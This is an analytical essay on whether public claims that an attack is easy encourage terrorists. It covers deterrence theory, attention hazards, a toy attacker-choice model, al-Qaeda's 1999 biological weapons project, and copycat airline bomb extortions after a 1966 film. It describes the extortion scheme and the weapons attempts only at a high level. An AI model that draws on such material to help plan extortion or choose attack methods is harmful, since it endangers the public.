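# Dissuasion in counterterrorism: does saying an attack is easy encourage attackers?

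## What dissuasion is and how a public claim can change an attacker's choice

In defence policy and counterterrorism, dissuasion means persuading an actor not to acquire a weapon or plan an attack by showing that the likely losses outweigh the likely gains. The actor may be a government considering a weapons programme or a violent group choosing among methods. In both cases, dissuasion takes place before the actor has a weapon to use.

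Public statements can also encourage attackers. Officials asking for money, scientists reporting a weakness and journalists covering both often tell the public that a certain kind of attack would be easy, or that nobody is ready for it. A statement about how easy or hard an attack would be is a feasibility claim, and would-be attackers can hear it too. People disagree about whether feasibility claims have in fact encouraged attackers. The question matters in practice because a society that never discusses its weak points will have trouble fixing them.

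### Dissuasion and deterrence

Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening retaliation, while deterrence by denial does so by convincing the attacker that defences will make it fail. The terms go back at least to Snyder's *Deterrence by denial and punishment* (1959). In *Deterring Terrorism* (2005/06), Trager and Zagorcheva extend them from states to terrorist groups. They quote Snyder's distinction that punishment mainly affects how much harm the attacker expects to suffer, and denial affects the attacker's estimate of its chance of gaining the objective. Against terrorists, they write, denial means hardening targets until an attack no longer looks worth trying, and convincing the group that the state will make no concessions under attack. A hidden barrier may stop an attacker, but it is not deterrence by denial because it cannot discourage someone who does not know about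 it.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, defines denial more broadly in an essay for the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024). On her definition, the attacker expects strong defences to defeat a first strike and massive retaliation to follow it. The usual definition does not include retaliation. The difference matters when the attacker is a small group that nobody can find, because vaccines still work against such a group but a threat to strike back does not. Her own argument also seems to need only the narrower definition, because her five conditions for credible denial of a biological attack all concern defence: rapid detection, a public health system that can bear a long emergency, quick development of medicines, coordination across government, and public cooperation.

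Dissuasion comes earlier than both kinds of deterrence. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley uses "deterrence" when a weapon already exists and "dissuasion" when it does not. They also differ in where the attacker's burdens come from. Many of the burdens she wants potential attackers to consider are ones no government imposes, such as years of work, scarce expertise and a high rate of failure. Trager and Zagorcheva count a strategy as deterrence only if the deterring state imposes the burden, at least in some circumstances. By their test, truthfully telling a group that a weapon is very hard to make is persuasion, not deterrence.

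According to Kugler, in *Dissuasion as a Strategic Concept* (2002), the French often used *dissuasion* as a synonym for deterrence during the Cold War. American planners had the idea of dissuasion before they settled on the word. Krepinevich (2006), in *Dissuasion Strategy*, a study for the Pentagon, traces the idea to the "competitive strategies" that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger formally adopted in 1986. These aimed to steer the Soviet Union into military competition that threatened the United States less, or that the Soviets were bad at. A panel that Congress set up in 1997 wrote of dissuading "prospective competitors". In September 2001, the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* made "dissuading future military competition" one of four official goals, alongside assuring allies, deterring threats and defeating enemies.

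Donald Rumsfeld, then defense secretary, did not define dissuasion. Stephen Cambone, one of the officials who shaped the review, explained that December that rivals should understand "before you even start, that these are not going to be winning efforts". Krepinevich calls this "pre-deterrence". His formal definition covers any action that increases the cost, or reduces the benefit, that the target perceives in developing, expanding or transferring a threatening capability. Public speech is relevant because it can change these perceptions without anyone building a defence.

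Writers have used "dissuasion" to mean different things. Kugler applied it to countries that were neither friends nor enemies, and he warned that heavy-handed dissuasion could backfire by driving them to arm or to look for ways around American strengths. He also recalls that the concept first entered American strategy as a guide to homeland security and missile defence, on the theory that strong defences would make terrorism less likely, which is deterrence by denial. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments' *Dissuasion Strategy* acknowledges "significant uncertainty and even confusion" about what dissuasion is and how it differs from deterrence. Later work did not settle the meaning. In *Sharpening the Blunt Tool*, advice to an incoming American administration, dissuading an opponent means offering it opportunities for restraint. Research on terrorism has added more terms. A review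 by NSI (2024) discusses models that include "deterrence by delegitimization" and "cumulative deterrence", and calls for more precision.

Terrorist groups may be open to dissuasion even when their attackers are willing to die. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that the groups, if not every individual in them, usually rank their goals and choose the means that best serve them. They add that a major attack takes long preparation and needs helpers who are less committed than the attackers, so a change in what the group expects to lose, or in its chance of success, can still affect the plan early on. Dissuasion would have to work during this early period, when a careless claim that an attack is easy could also do harm.

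### What a feasibility claim can change

Attackers have to think of a method before they can weigh it. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) supplied the standard term, "attention hazard", for the risk that pointing to a dangerous possibility makes people pursue it, even if every fact was already public. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways of doing harm, so an adversary faces a "vast search task" in finding the one most likely to succeed. A public debate about a country's worst vulnerability narrows that search, and the better defenders focus the debate, the more it helps the adversary. In a 1999 memo that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley quotes, al-Qaeda's deputy leader gave much the same explanation for his group's interest in biological weapons.

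Bostrom distinguishes an attention hazard from an idea hazard, in which a general idea is enough for someone with the right preparation to work out the rest. In an attention hazard, the idea may have been available in libraries for decades. He notes that trying to conceal an idea is also risky, because an adversary who discovers a clumsy attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. His paper covers only true information. Many claims that an attack is easy are exaggerated and so fall partly outside his definition, but they can draw attention as well as true claims can.

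A claim that an attack is easy may also reach someone who already has the method in mind and raise the perceived chance of success, which is the attacker's own estimate and may differ greatly from the true chance. A group without laboratory experience has little to base an estimate on, so an expert's remark that a competent amateur could carry out the attack may be the best evidence the group has. A claim that the attack is difficult should lower the estimate, but attackers have some reason to doubt discouraging news from their enemies.

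Statements about weak defences raise the damage an attacker expects to cause. An attacker who hears that hospitals would run out of beds learns nothing about whether a weapon would work, but learns a good deal about what would follow if it did. But Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that claiming to be ready for a biological attack while defences are weak can also invite states and groups to develop the weapons, and that a foreign government may mistake the defensive preparations for a weapons programme.

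### A simple model of the choice

A one-line formula shows how these effects combine:

value = perceived chance of success × payoff − cost

The attacker works out the value of each option and picks the one with the highest value. Schaub (2009) describes deterrence similarly, with an adversary comparing the expected value of complying with that of defying. Real groups do not calculate this way. The payoff stands for whatever they want, whether deaths, fear or publicity. The figures below are invented.

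| Option | Perceived chance of success | Payoff | Cost | Value to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Exotic method, before a claim of ease | 0.01 | 200 | 5 | −3 |
| Exotic method, after a claim of ease | 0.10 | 200 | 5 | 15 |

Before the claim, the attacker chooses the familiar method, which has a value of 4. The exotic method would do twenty times as much if it worked, but the attacker gives it one chance in a hundred, so its value is 0.01 × 200 − 5 = −3. A public claim of ease then raises the perceived chance to 0.10 and the value to 15, and the attacker switches. The attacker need not believe the claim in full, because the exotic method becomes the better choice once its perceived chance passes 0.045, where 200 × 0.045 − 5 = 4. Someone who hears "one in ten" and halves that estimate to 0.05 would still switch.

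Because chance and payoff multiply, a warning that raises both can change the attacker's choice with a smaller rise in each. If the perceived chance stays at 0.01, talk of weak defences has to raise the payoff from 200 to more than 900, a factor of four and a half, before the attacker switches to the exotic method. If the same warning also makes the attack sound easier, chance and payoff each need to rise only slightly more than twofold. Cost matters less in this example. Even if the exotic method looked free, its value at a perceived chance of 0.01 would be only 2, and the attacker would stay with the familiar method. A person with no familiar method, however, would prefer any option worth more than zero to doing nothing.

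Before a group can estimate a method's value, one of its members has to think of the method. Otherwise the group won't consider it, however high its value would be.

In the model, claims of ease matter most for people who are closer to undecided. An attacker who puts the exotic payoff at 1,000 already values the method at 5, and would choose it without hearing any claim. Trager and Zagorcheva describe the general problem that even a small probability of success will not deter someone whose motivation is high enough.

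Substitution is a move from one method or target to another when their relative appeal changes, and defences can cause it as well as words. Jackson (2007), in *Assessing the Benefits of Homeland Security Efforts*, cautions that a static picture of the risk is misleading because violent groups change their behaviour when defences limit them. Morral and Jackson (2009), in *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, examine the possibility that successful deterrence at one target raises the danger to another, perhaps one that the defender values highly. In the example, suppose that better security halves the familiar method's chance of success to 0.25. Its value falls from 4 to 1.5, and the perceived chance of success at which the attacker switches to the exotic method falls from 0.045 to 0.0325. Better protection against ordinary attacks therefore reduces the exaggeration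 needed to make an unusual attack attractive.

All this assumes an attacker who compares options. In *More Options for Quantifying Deterrence and Reducing Critical Infrastructure Risk*, a modelling exercise with made-up data on ports, whether it was better to publicise or obscure defences depended on how attackers perceive and rank their options. If an attacker is set on a single target, publicising or obscuring the defences might not change the expected risk. A claim that some other method is easy would presumably have no effect on such an attacker either.

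### The diversion argument

The table shows only what the attacker believes, but the harm to victims depends on the true chance of success. Suppose that the payoff to the attacker equals the harm to the victims. The familiar attack then does expected harm of 0.5 × 10, or 5. If the true chance of the exotic attack is still 0.01, its expected harm is 0.01 × 200, or 2. The claim that the exotic attack is easy has misled the attacker into a worse plan, and expected harm has fallen from 5 to 2. The switch raises expected harm if the true chance is above 0.025.

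This is the diversion argument, that exaggeration may lead attackers to waste effort on methods that rarely work. It looks even stronger if money limits the attacker, because the 5 units that buy one exotic attempt, with an expected harm of 2, would buy five familiar attacks, with a total expected harm of 25. But a group that compares methods by payoff per unit spent is also harder to divert. Familiar attacks give it an expected payoff of 5 per unit, and the exotic method matches that only if the group believes its chance of success is 0.125. A claim that the chance is 0.10 would therefore not change the group's choice.

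The idea has Cold War precedents. Weinberger's competitive strategies were meant to draw the Soviet Union into fields where it performed badly. Intelligence services valued double agents partly because they could plant disinformation and tie down an adversary's people and money "in useless activity", in the words of an article in the CIA's *Studies* writers' guide (2025).

In the late 1960s the United States ran a covert deception that may have backfired, falsely implying to the Soviet Union that America had a clandestine biological weapons programme. The historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", in a passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, because it may have reinforced a Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. They think it may have led to the massive expansion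 of one Soviet weapon programme, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), Garthoff asked whether American intelligence had been "a little too clever". A separate operation fed the Soviets secret formulas for chemical weapons, which "could have spurred" Moscow to make a more powerful one, according to the publisher's description of *Cassidy's Run* (Penguin Random House, 2000).

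The historians are right to be cautious, since the Soviet Union had its own reasons for building such weapons. The false message was also about what a rival possessed rather than how easy an attack would be. And according to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, the programme spent its last twenty years trying to develop new engineered pathogens and failed. Still, a deceiver who hopes an enemy will waste its resources has little control over what the enemy learns in the process.

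Terrorist groups can also learn from early failures. If this raises a group's true chance of success from 0.01 to 0.03, the expected harm of its next exotic attempt is 6, which is more than that of the familiar attack it replaced.

A claim that an attack is easy may also attract people who would otherwise have done nothing. In the example, each diverted attacker reduces expected harm by 3 units, and each new attacker adds 2. The claim therefore reduces expected harm overall only if it attracts fewer than three new attackers for every two it diverts. Nobody has figures for the size of either group.

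Average harm is also an incomplete measure of the danger. Ten independent attempts, each with a true chance of 0.01, have almost a one in ten chance of producing at least one success, and a society may reasonably fear one catastrophe more than a string of smaller attacks with the same expected toll. The victims' loss may also exceed what the attacker was counting on. If a success would cause the victims more than 500 units of harm, the switch is harmful even at a true chance of 0.01.

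The true chance can only be estimated. Suppose an expert is 90 percent sure it is 0.01 but allows a 10 percent possibility that it is 0.2. The weighted average is 0.029, which is above the level at which diversion starts to do harm.

In the example, the diversion argument works only if the public claim of 0.10 is at least four times too high. A scientist who sincerely believes that the chance is 0.10 must expect the switch to raise harm from 5 to 20. Diversion therefore cannot justify an honest warning, though it may console the scientist later if the warning turns out to have been wrong. An honest warning can be justified because defenders hear it too and may reduce the true chance or the damage, a benefit that the simple model leaves out.

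### What evidence would show that a claim encouraged an attack

Morral and Jackson describe deterrence as a concept that is "not well measured or understood", and encouragement is no easier to measure. People decide in private whether to attack, and those who drop a plan seldom leave a record of it. Listing improved defences or alarming headlines therefore does not show that either changed anyone's decision.

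The best evidence that a public claim changed an attacker's choice would be papers that the attacker wrote before the attack and never meant to publish. They would need to show that the attacker came across the claim, had not been considering the method until then, and treated the claim as a reason to start. If the attacker was already interested in the method, the claim can at most have strengthened that interest. Statements made after an arrest are weaker evidence, because a defendant may want to boast or to blame somebody else.

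Copied details are more limited evidence. If a plot reproduces a peculiar feature of one broadcast, such as a mistake, the broadcast was probably a source. But the attacker might still have gone ahead with a different method without the broadcast.

Where incidents are common, a rise in threats or attempts soon after publicity would be good evidence of an effect if the new incidents were of the publicised kind and came from places the publicity reached, and if other places saw no such rise. Even then, the police and newspapers may simply have begun to record incidents they used to ignore. The diversion argument also requires a matching fall in other kinds of attack by the same sort of people. Without that fall, it is more likely that the claim drew in newcomers.

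Publicity might lead to a hoax telephone call, a passing interest, an attempt to buy equipment or an attack, and proof that it caused hoaxes is not proof that it caused attacks. A private note may show that a claim drew a group's attention to a method without showing whether the group thought the method any more likely to work. Evidence that claims do not encourage attackers is even harder to collect. A group that heard such claims for years and kept using guns and explosives would be evidence of this, but a researcher who starts from known plots to use exotic weapons will miss it.

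## The 1999 al-Qaeda memo on biological and chemical weapons

On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, that al-Qaeda had noticed biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying that they were simple to make. Within weeks the two men had started a project to develop such weapons. The message is the nearest thing to private written evidence that saying an attack is easy encouraged an attacker.

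### How the message came to light

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the find on 31 December 2001. *PC apparently used by al-Qaida leaders reveals details*, by Cullison and Higgins, described a desktop computer that al-Qaeda's leaders in Kabul had evidently used for four years. It held hundreds of documents and videos dating from early 1997 to the autumn of 2001. One was a letter requesting an interview with the Afghan commander Ahmed Shah Massoud. Two men posing as journalists mortally wounded him on 9 September 2001.

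According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the newspaper paid $1,100 to a looter, who said he had taken the computer after an American air raid that November. Cullison later dated the theft to 12 November and named Zawahiri as the computer's main user, in an account covered by ArtsJournal (2004). A looter's word is weak evidence of where a document came from, but the newspaper said that American officials had confirmed the files as authentic, and the name of the "journalist" in the Massoud letter matches the name on the passport that one of the killers carried.

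### What Zawahiri wrote

Cullison published a longer text in a 2004 article for the *Atlantic Monthly*. René Pita, who teaches chemical defence in Madrid, and Rohan Gunaratna, a terrorism scholar in Singapore, quote it in an article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Zawahiri had read most of a book about the weapons and was passing on what he had learned. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, the historian Milton Leitenberg (2005) guesses that the book was a 1973 volume by a peace research institute.

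Zawahiri noted that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War. He wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to ..." by repeatedly voicing concern that the weapons were simple to make from easily available materials.

Zawahiri's other points were about what the weapons could do. He thought they were as destructive as nuclear weapons and very hard to defend against, and he noted that a germ attack often goes undetected for days, which increases the number of victims. In the simple model of an attacker's choice, these points mostly raise the payoff. He could have taken all of them from the book without hearing any public warning.

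He also did not plan as if the weapons were easy to make. He told Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to proceed, and he attached a list of scientific articles and books for somebody to obtain. He seems to have believed his enemies when they said the weapons were within reach, but not to have thought that an amateur could make them.

He also presented the advice about a specialist as something he and Atef had "previously discussed". The message therefore continues an earlier conversation, and the published text has gaps. That conversation may have begun with an American broadcast or with something else.

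### The project called Yogurt

Pita and Gunaratna say the project began in May 1999. Its code name was al-Zabadi, Arabic for yogurt, and its budget was $2,000 to $4,000. Leitenberg describes this as the initial investment, so al-Qaeda may have spent more later. But money was tight, and in another message from the Kabul files, quoted in History News Network's *Al Qaeda at the Office* (2004), Zawahiri demands that a subordinate explain a $756 mobile-phone bill.

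Al-Qaeda first worked on a chemical weapon, but after several months Zawahiri considered this "wasted effort and money". The biological work depended on finding trained people. Al-Qaeda recruited Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a microbiologist at a Pakistani research council, who wrote to Zawahiri from Europe in 1999. Rauf had attended scientific conferences there, or at least obtained their papers, and had visited a high-security laboratory. He reported that he had failed to obtain either a disease-causing strain of anthrax or vaccines to protect the workers, and he asked for more money.

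American forces found Rauf's letters near Kandahar, and Leitenberg got them declassified in 2004. He concluded from them that Rauf was not prepared to do any of the laboratory work himself. Zawahiri dropped Rauf in 2000, according to Pita and Gunaratna, who interviewed intelligence officers involved in Rauf's arrest and questioning.

Al-Qaeda then turned to Yazid Sufaat, a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree in biological sciences from a Californian university. A leader of Jemaah Islamiyah, an allied group in Southeast Asia, introduced him to Zawahiri. Sufaat worked in Kandahar for some months in 2001, until the American invasion forced al-Qaeda out. He tried to restart the project in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached there refused to help. Malaysian police arrested him in December 2001.

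### The dispute over the laboratory

People disagree about whether Sufaat had a working laboratory and whether he had any dangerous organisms to grow in it, but nobody claims that al-Qaeda carried out a biological attack.

Leitenberg doubts both. He found no sign in the declassified papers that any laboratory work had begun, and he thinks the Kandahar site held little equipment. Sufaat's "several months" there included about four supply trips to Pakistan. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the American forces, said in February 2002 that searches of more than 110 sites had produced no evidence that al-Qaeda had managed to make a chemical or biological weapon.

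The official inquiries went further. The 9/11 Commission, quoted by Leitenberg, wrote that Sufaat spent several months trying to cultivate anthrax in a laboratory he had helped set up near Kandahar airport. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential panel on intelligence failures, published its *Case Study* of al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. It found an "extensive, well-organized" biological programme that had run for two years before September 2001, with commercial equipment and specially trained operators at two sites. The panel had also seen reports that al-Qaeda had isolated cultures of an "Agent X", which Leitenberg thinks was almost certainly anthrax, but it warned that these reports might be unreliable. One of its members told Leitenberg that the intelligence deserved at least as much scepticism as the claims about Iraq's biological weapons.

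Harmouch (2025) gives the strongest version in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, stating that Rauf and Sufaat set up a laboratory and obtained anthrax strains, and that only the invasion stopped them. According to the Deccan Herald, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer who led the agency's task force on the subject, also holds that al-Qaeda had a laboratory and deadly strains before September 2001.

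The evidence for an equipped site is fairly good, but the evidence for a deadly strain is much weaker. Rauf's letters record failure, and the public claims of success seem to go back to reports that the presidential panel itself did not fully trust. Leitenberg adds that the only anthrax available to the group in Afghanistan was a strain used to make animal vaccine. If al-Qaeda got that strain, it would have "obtained a strain" without coming much closer to a weapon.

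### Whether the warnings caused the programme

Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had little reason to lie about where the idea came from. Both men also had the power to act on it, and did so within weeks. Few claims about the effect of public warnings have such direct support.

The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because people who are already planning a project will naturally write to each other about it shortly before it starts. The message records Zawahiri's recollection of how his interest began, but he did not say when that was or whose warnings he had heard.

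Salama and Hansell, in *Does Intent Equal Capability?*, trace bin Laden's interest in weapons of mass destruction to about 1994, when he was living in Sudan, and write that his chemical weapons research began in a laboratory in Khartoum. They also mention an alleged attempt by his associates in the mid-1990s to buy anthrax and plague bacteria in Kazakhstan. If that happened, some people in al-Qaeda knew about biological weapons well before Zawahiri's message. But Salama and Hansell caution that most reports of this kind are uncorroborated.

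Zawahiri's "we" may explain part of the conflict. He led an Egyptian group that formally joined forces with bin Laden only in February 1998, so he may not have known everything bin Laden's people had tried in Sudan. Atef presumably knew more. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that Zawahiri himself may have looked for weapons of mass destruction on earlier travels, though nobody has established the purpose of those trips.

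George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, gave another explanation. He wrote that al-Qaeda became interested after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. His account and Zawahiri's could both be true, since the Tokyo attack also gave Western officials a reason to start issuing warnings.

Harmouch attributes al-Qaeda's work to a "longstanding ambition" to acquire such weapons, and bin Laden said publicly in 1998 that acquiring them was a religious duty. In private he may have been less keen. Asharq Al-Awsat's *The Afghan-Arabs Part Two* (2005) summarises a book by a theorist of the Arab fighters in Afghanistan, who describes the debate among al-Qaeda's leaders. By his account, Atef was enthusiastic and ran the weapons plan, while bin Laden was unconvinced because he thought the United States would give way after two or three conventional attacks.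 Atef's project eventually halted, although neither man ever stopped trying to get the weapons.

According to the same account, the leaders who wanted these weapons thought their knowledge would allow them to make only "primitive things". They also suspected that American talk about the danger was meant to make Muslims afraid even to think about the subject. If so, this attempt at dissuasion evidently did not work on Atef.

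Salama and Hansell describe a similar debate, which they date to after the February 1998 union. The leaders first wanted the weapons to deter an American attack. They agreed to keep calling them weapons of mass destruction, despite their limited usefulness, because the name would frighten enemies and win respect. If the debate came before April 1999, al-Qaeda had already decided to seek biological weapons when Zawahiri wrote his message. But the date is uncertain. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, relied on a manuscript by a purported member of the leadership council and noted that it did not date the discussions. He cites *Asharq Al-Awsat* for the manuscript, so these accounts may all come from one witness.

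### Nuclear ambitions and biological ones

Much of the evidence for a long-standing ambition is about nuclear weapons, but Zawahiri's remark was not about them, and he mentioned them only as a standard of destructiveness. Jamal al-Fadl, an al-Qaeda defector, testified that he helped negotiate a $1.5 million purchase of uranium in Khartoum in late 1993 or early 1994. Harmouch writes that the group paid the money and that a test found the uranium genuine. Wesley writes that al-Fadl did not know what happened after the two sides agreed on the price, and that swindlers apparently cheated al-Qaeda in several such deals. Al-Qaeda's interest in nuclear weapons continued alongside its biological work. According to another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, the group's in-house weapons researcher asked his superiors before September 2001 whether they could get more nuclear information from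 Pakistani contacts.

Wesley thinks al-Qaeda was preoccupied with a nuclear deterrent until 1999 and set up its biological programme at about that time. He suggests that one reason was frustration with the lack of progress on nuclear weapons. That would be a case of substitution, and it fits Zawahiri's message well, since germs were supposedly as destructive as a nuclear bomb and his enemies kept saying they were cheap and simple.

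On this reading, al-Qaeda's leaders had wanted a weapon of mass destruction for years, for reasons of their own, but the warnings may have influenced which weapon they tried next. Harmouch's argument explains why they wanted such a weapon but does little to explain why the biological work began in earnest around 1999. Zawahiri's remark at least partly explains the timing.

Zawahiri had clearly come across statements that the weapons were easy to make, and he credited the enemy with drawing his attention to them, which is an attention hazard. But he did not write that the supposed ease was his reason for going ahead, so the evidence does not support a larger claim about the warnings' effect. Al-Qaeda had probably considered chemical weapons already, given the Khartoum laboratory, but it is unclear whether it had considered biological ones. The rest of the Kabul files, which go back to early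 1997, could provide a check. If they did not mention biological weapons before the message, his recollection would look more reliable.

### What the failure implies for the diversion argument

Al-Qaeda's unsuccessful work on biological weapons gives the diversion argument little support, because there is little sign that it took the place of attacks that would have succeeded. The project's budget of a few thousand dollars was too small to leave other operations short of money, and al-Qaeda carried out the September 11 attacks while the biological work was under way.

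Sufaat's career shows how little the laboratory work competed with conventional attacks. Before he went to Kandahar, he had lent his apartment to two of the future September 11 hijackers and taken part in the bombing of churches in Indonesia in December 2000. He may have done less harm in the laboratory than he would have elsewhere, but the project diverted only one man for a few months in his case. It must also have taken some of Zawahiri's and Atef's time, though nobody can measure how much.

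The group also learned from its failures. After its chemical work disappointed and an expert would not do experiments, it found someone who would. As far as the public evidence shows, it still lacked a deadly strain when the invasion ended the work. The project's failure by late 2001 is therefore weak evidence of how it would have fared if al-Qaeda had kept its Afghan base for another five years.

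The United States spent far more on defending against bioterrorism than al-Qaeda spent on its weapons program. The foreword to Leitenberg's study puts federal spending at almost $30 billion within four years, though the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters of 2001 prompted more of it than Sufaat's laboratory did.

### How later writers have used the memo

A blogger quoted the message in USS Clueless' *Giving the terrorists ideas* (2001) on the day the newspaper story appeared. Five days later Peter Klein, a producer for the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, said in WNYC's *Al-Qaeda Computer* (2002) that he had chills at the idea that al-Qaeda's leaders "had never thought of biological weapons" until the Western press began saying how simple they were.

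That treats Zawahiri's recollection as the history of the whole organisation. It also narrows "the enemy" to journalists, when Zawahiri could equally have meant officials or scientists. Klein was thinking of his own report on smallpox, but CBS first broadcast it in October 2000, eighteen months after Zawahiri wrote. Klein expected his finished reports to stay the same, but he said he would no longer consider asking a scientist to demonstrate a method on camera.

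Writers also disagree about what "them" refers to in Zawahiri's sentence. Leitenberg quotes it with "biological weapons" inserted in brackets. Peter Bergen, in a passage from *The Osama bin Laden I Know* reproduced by 911plus, inserts "chemical and biological". Bergen's interpretation seems safer, because Zawahiri's reading list covered both kinds and the project's first work was chemical. It also makes the remark harder to believe as a historical account, because al-Qaeda's interest in chemical weapons before 1999 is better documented than its interest in biological ones.

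Leitenberg draws the strongest conclusion from the memo, arguing that inflated predictions about bioterrorism "induced interest in BW [biological weapons] in the wrong audiences". The memo is good evidence that such predictions reached al-Qaeda, but weaker evidence that they created its interest. Leitenberg himself dates al-Qaeda's biological efforts in Afghanistan from 1997 or 1998, which leaves little time for the predictions to have come first.

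He also identifies the warning Zawahiri had in mind as a television appearance by the American defense secretary, William Cohen, in November 1997, citing a personal communication and his own earlier book. Pita and Gunaratna say only that it was "possibly" Cohen, and add that someone allegedly found a photograph of the appearance in Afghanistan. Even if the photograph was there, it would not show when al-Qaeda acquired it or whether Zawahiri ever saw it. Zawahiri also wrote that the enemy had expressed concerns "repeatedly", which a single broadcast would not explain.

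## Threats that followed publicity: a 1966 airliner film and the anthrax warnings of the 1990s

Zawahiri's memo records one man's recollection of how his interest began. Two American cases offer a different kind of evidence, which is counts of threats before and after publicity. In 1966 a television film about a bomb on an airliner seems to have set off a series of similar threats. In the late 1990s, while officials were warning the public about anthrax, Americans began to receive hundreds of false anthrax threats. Hardly any of the people who made these threats wanted a weapon, which limits what either case can show about terrorists.

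### *The Doomsday Flight*

NBC first broadcast *The Doomsday Flight*, a thriller by Rod Serling, on 13 December 1966. In the film, a caller demands money from an airline and says a bomb on one of its planes will explode if the plane descends to land. The pilot outwits him by landing at a high-altitude airport.

The film drew the second-highest ratings of the season. Pearson's *The Twilight Zone’s Rod Serling Accidentally Inspired Real Bomb Threats* repeats the writer Marc Scott Zicree's count of eight similar threats in the six days after the premiere, with TWA and Pan Am among the targets. *The Power of Social Modeling*, an article about the work of the psychologist Albert Bandura, reports an eightfold increase in extortion attempts of this kind. Neither source says how many there were before the film. The number was probably close to zero, since the supposed bomb was so peculiar, and an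 eightfold increase from such a low number would mean little.

Even so, the threats are fairly good evidence of imitation, because they came within days and copied an odd detail of the plot. Bandura went further and said that the crimes "would not have occurred" without television. That is harder to know, because someone who wanted to extort money from an airline could have phoned in a threat about an ordinary bomb.

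A hoaxer only has to make a telephone call, so the film could prompt hoaxes without convincing anyone that such a bomb was easy to build. In the simple model of an attacker's choice, a call that takes almost no effort is worth making even for a slim chance of a ransom. This may be why viewers copied a scheme that fails in the film.

### The Qantas extortion

The most expensive imitation came more than four years later. On 26 May 1971 a man calling himself Mr Brown told the Australian airline Qantas that a jet flying from Sydney to Hong Kong carried a bomb that would explode if the plane descended. Qantas paid him $500,000, and he then revealed that there was no bomb.

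The press reports collected in *Censorship of Skyjacked (1972)* give unusually direct evidence of where Peter Macari got the idea. A witness told the court that in March 1971 he and Macari had watched a film about an aircraft on the television in Macari's van. When it ended, Macari said something like "that would be a good way to make money". Macari's lawyer tried to keep the film out of evidence as irrelevant and prejudicial, but the magistrate admitted it and watched it with the defendants. Macari later pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to 15 years. The judge thought it apparent that the idea had come from the film, though he said Macari had added cunning of his own. One of Macari's additions was to give the airline physical proof that he could make such a bomb.

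Macari made the remark two months before the crime, when he did not yet need an excuse. But the police were inclined to think that he was already considering a bomb extortion when he saw the film that March. He told them that a man named Ken had suggested the idea to him in January, and that it was Ken who had seen the film. The police did not believe that Ken existed. A Sydney station had also shown the film in 1970, so Macari may have seen it twice. Either an earlier showing started his interest, or the film gave him a workable plan for an extortion he already wanted to commit.

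Airline officials linked two other extortion attempts that spring, against Western Airlines and National Airlines, to reruns of the film. Western paid $25,000. In August a caller demanded $250,000 for a British jumbo jet with 380 passengers, and the plane landed safely at Denver, much as the one in the film had. The crew may have thought of this themselves, but if they got the idea from the film, then the film was useful to defenders as well as extortionists.

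### Requests not to show the film

That same month John Shaffer, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration, asked 500 television stations in 150 cities not to show *The Doomsday Flight*. He wrote that whenever a station shows the film, the number of anonymous bomb threats to local airlines "rises significantly".

The reruns could have provided the best evidence in this case. Stations showed the film on different dates, so an analyst could compare threats in cities where it had just run with threats elsewhere in the same week. Shaffer's sentence describes the result such a comparison might give, but without figures a reader cannot tell how large the increases were or how often threats did not increase.

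According to Pearson, only 20 stations agreed to stop showing the film, although its distributor eventually withdrew it from television. Serling said that an airline pilots' association had asked him to withdraw the film when it was new, but that he had no control over its distribution. In May 1971 he told reporters that he hadn't realised "there were that many kooks in the woodwork".

Australia went further with another film, *Skyjacked*, a Hollywood drama about a hijacking. The government banned it in August 1972 at the request of the country's airline pilots, who cited the Qantas case. The ban lasted only seven months, and the plot was already public, since the novel behind the film had sold more than 6,000 copies in Australia. The ban might still have had some effect, because an attention hazard depends on how many people notice an idea, and far more people would have seen a Charlton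 Heston film than read the book.

### Whether hijackings spread by imitation

Clusters of similar crimes also arise by chance. Even if hijackings happened independently and at a steady average rate, some months would have several and others none. Hijackings are in some ways a better test of imitation than telephone threats, because attempts are almost always recorded and the hijacker risks prison or death.

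Holden (1986) examined hijacking attempts in the United States between 1968 and 1972. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, call it the most detailed study of the question up to that time. Holden separated hijackers who wanted to be taken somewhere, often Cuba, from those who wanted money. He then tested whether the rate of new attempts increased after earlier ones. In outline, a model of this kind has two parts:

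rate of attempts = background rate + extra attempts prompted by earlier hijackings

The second part jumps after a hijacking and then fades. If hijackers do not imitate one another, it should come out close to zero.

Each successful hijacking for transport led on average to 0.75 further attempts, with a median delay of 60 days, and this effect accounted for 53 percent of all attempts of that type. Each successful extortion led on average to two more attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, and the effect accounted for 85 percent of all extortion attempts. The last figure implies that an average extortion attempt, successful or not, prompted about 0.85 others. Since that is below one, a wave eventually dies out, but one unprompted attempt still leads on average to a total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.85), or between six and seven, attempts, including the first. For transport hijackings, the same calculation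 gives about two.

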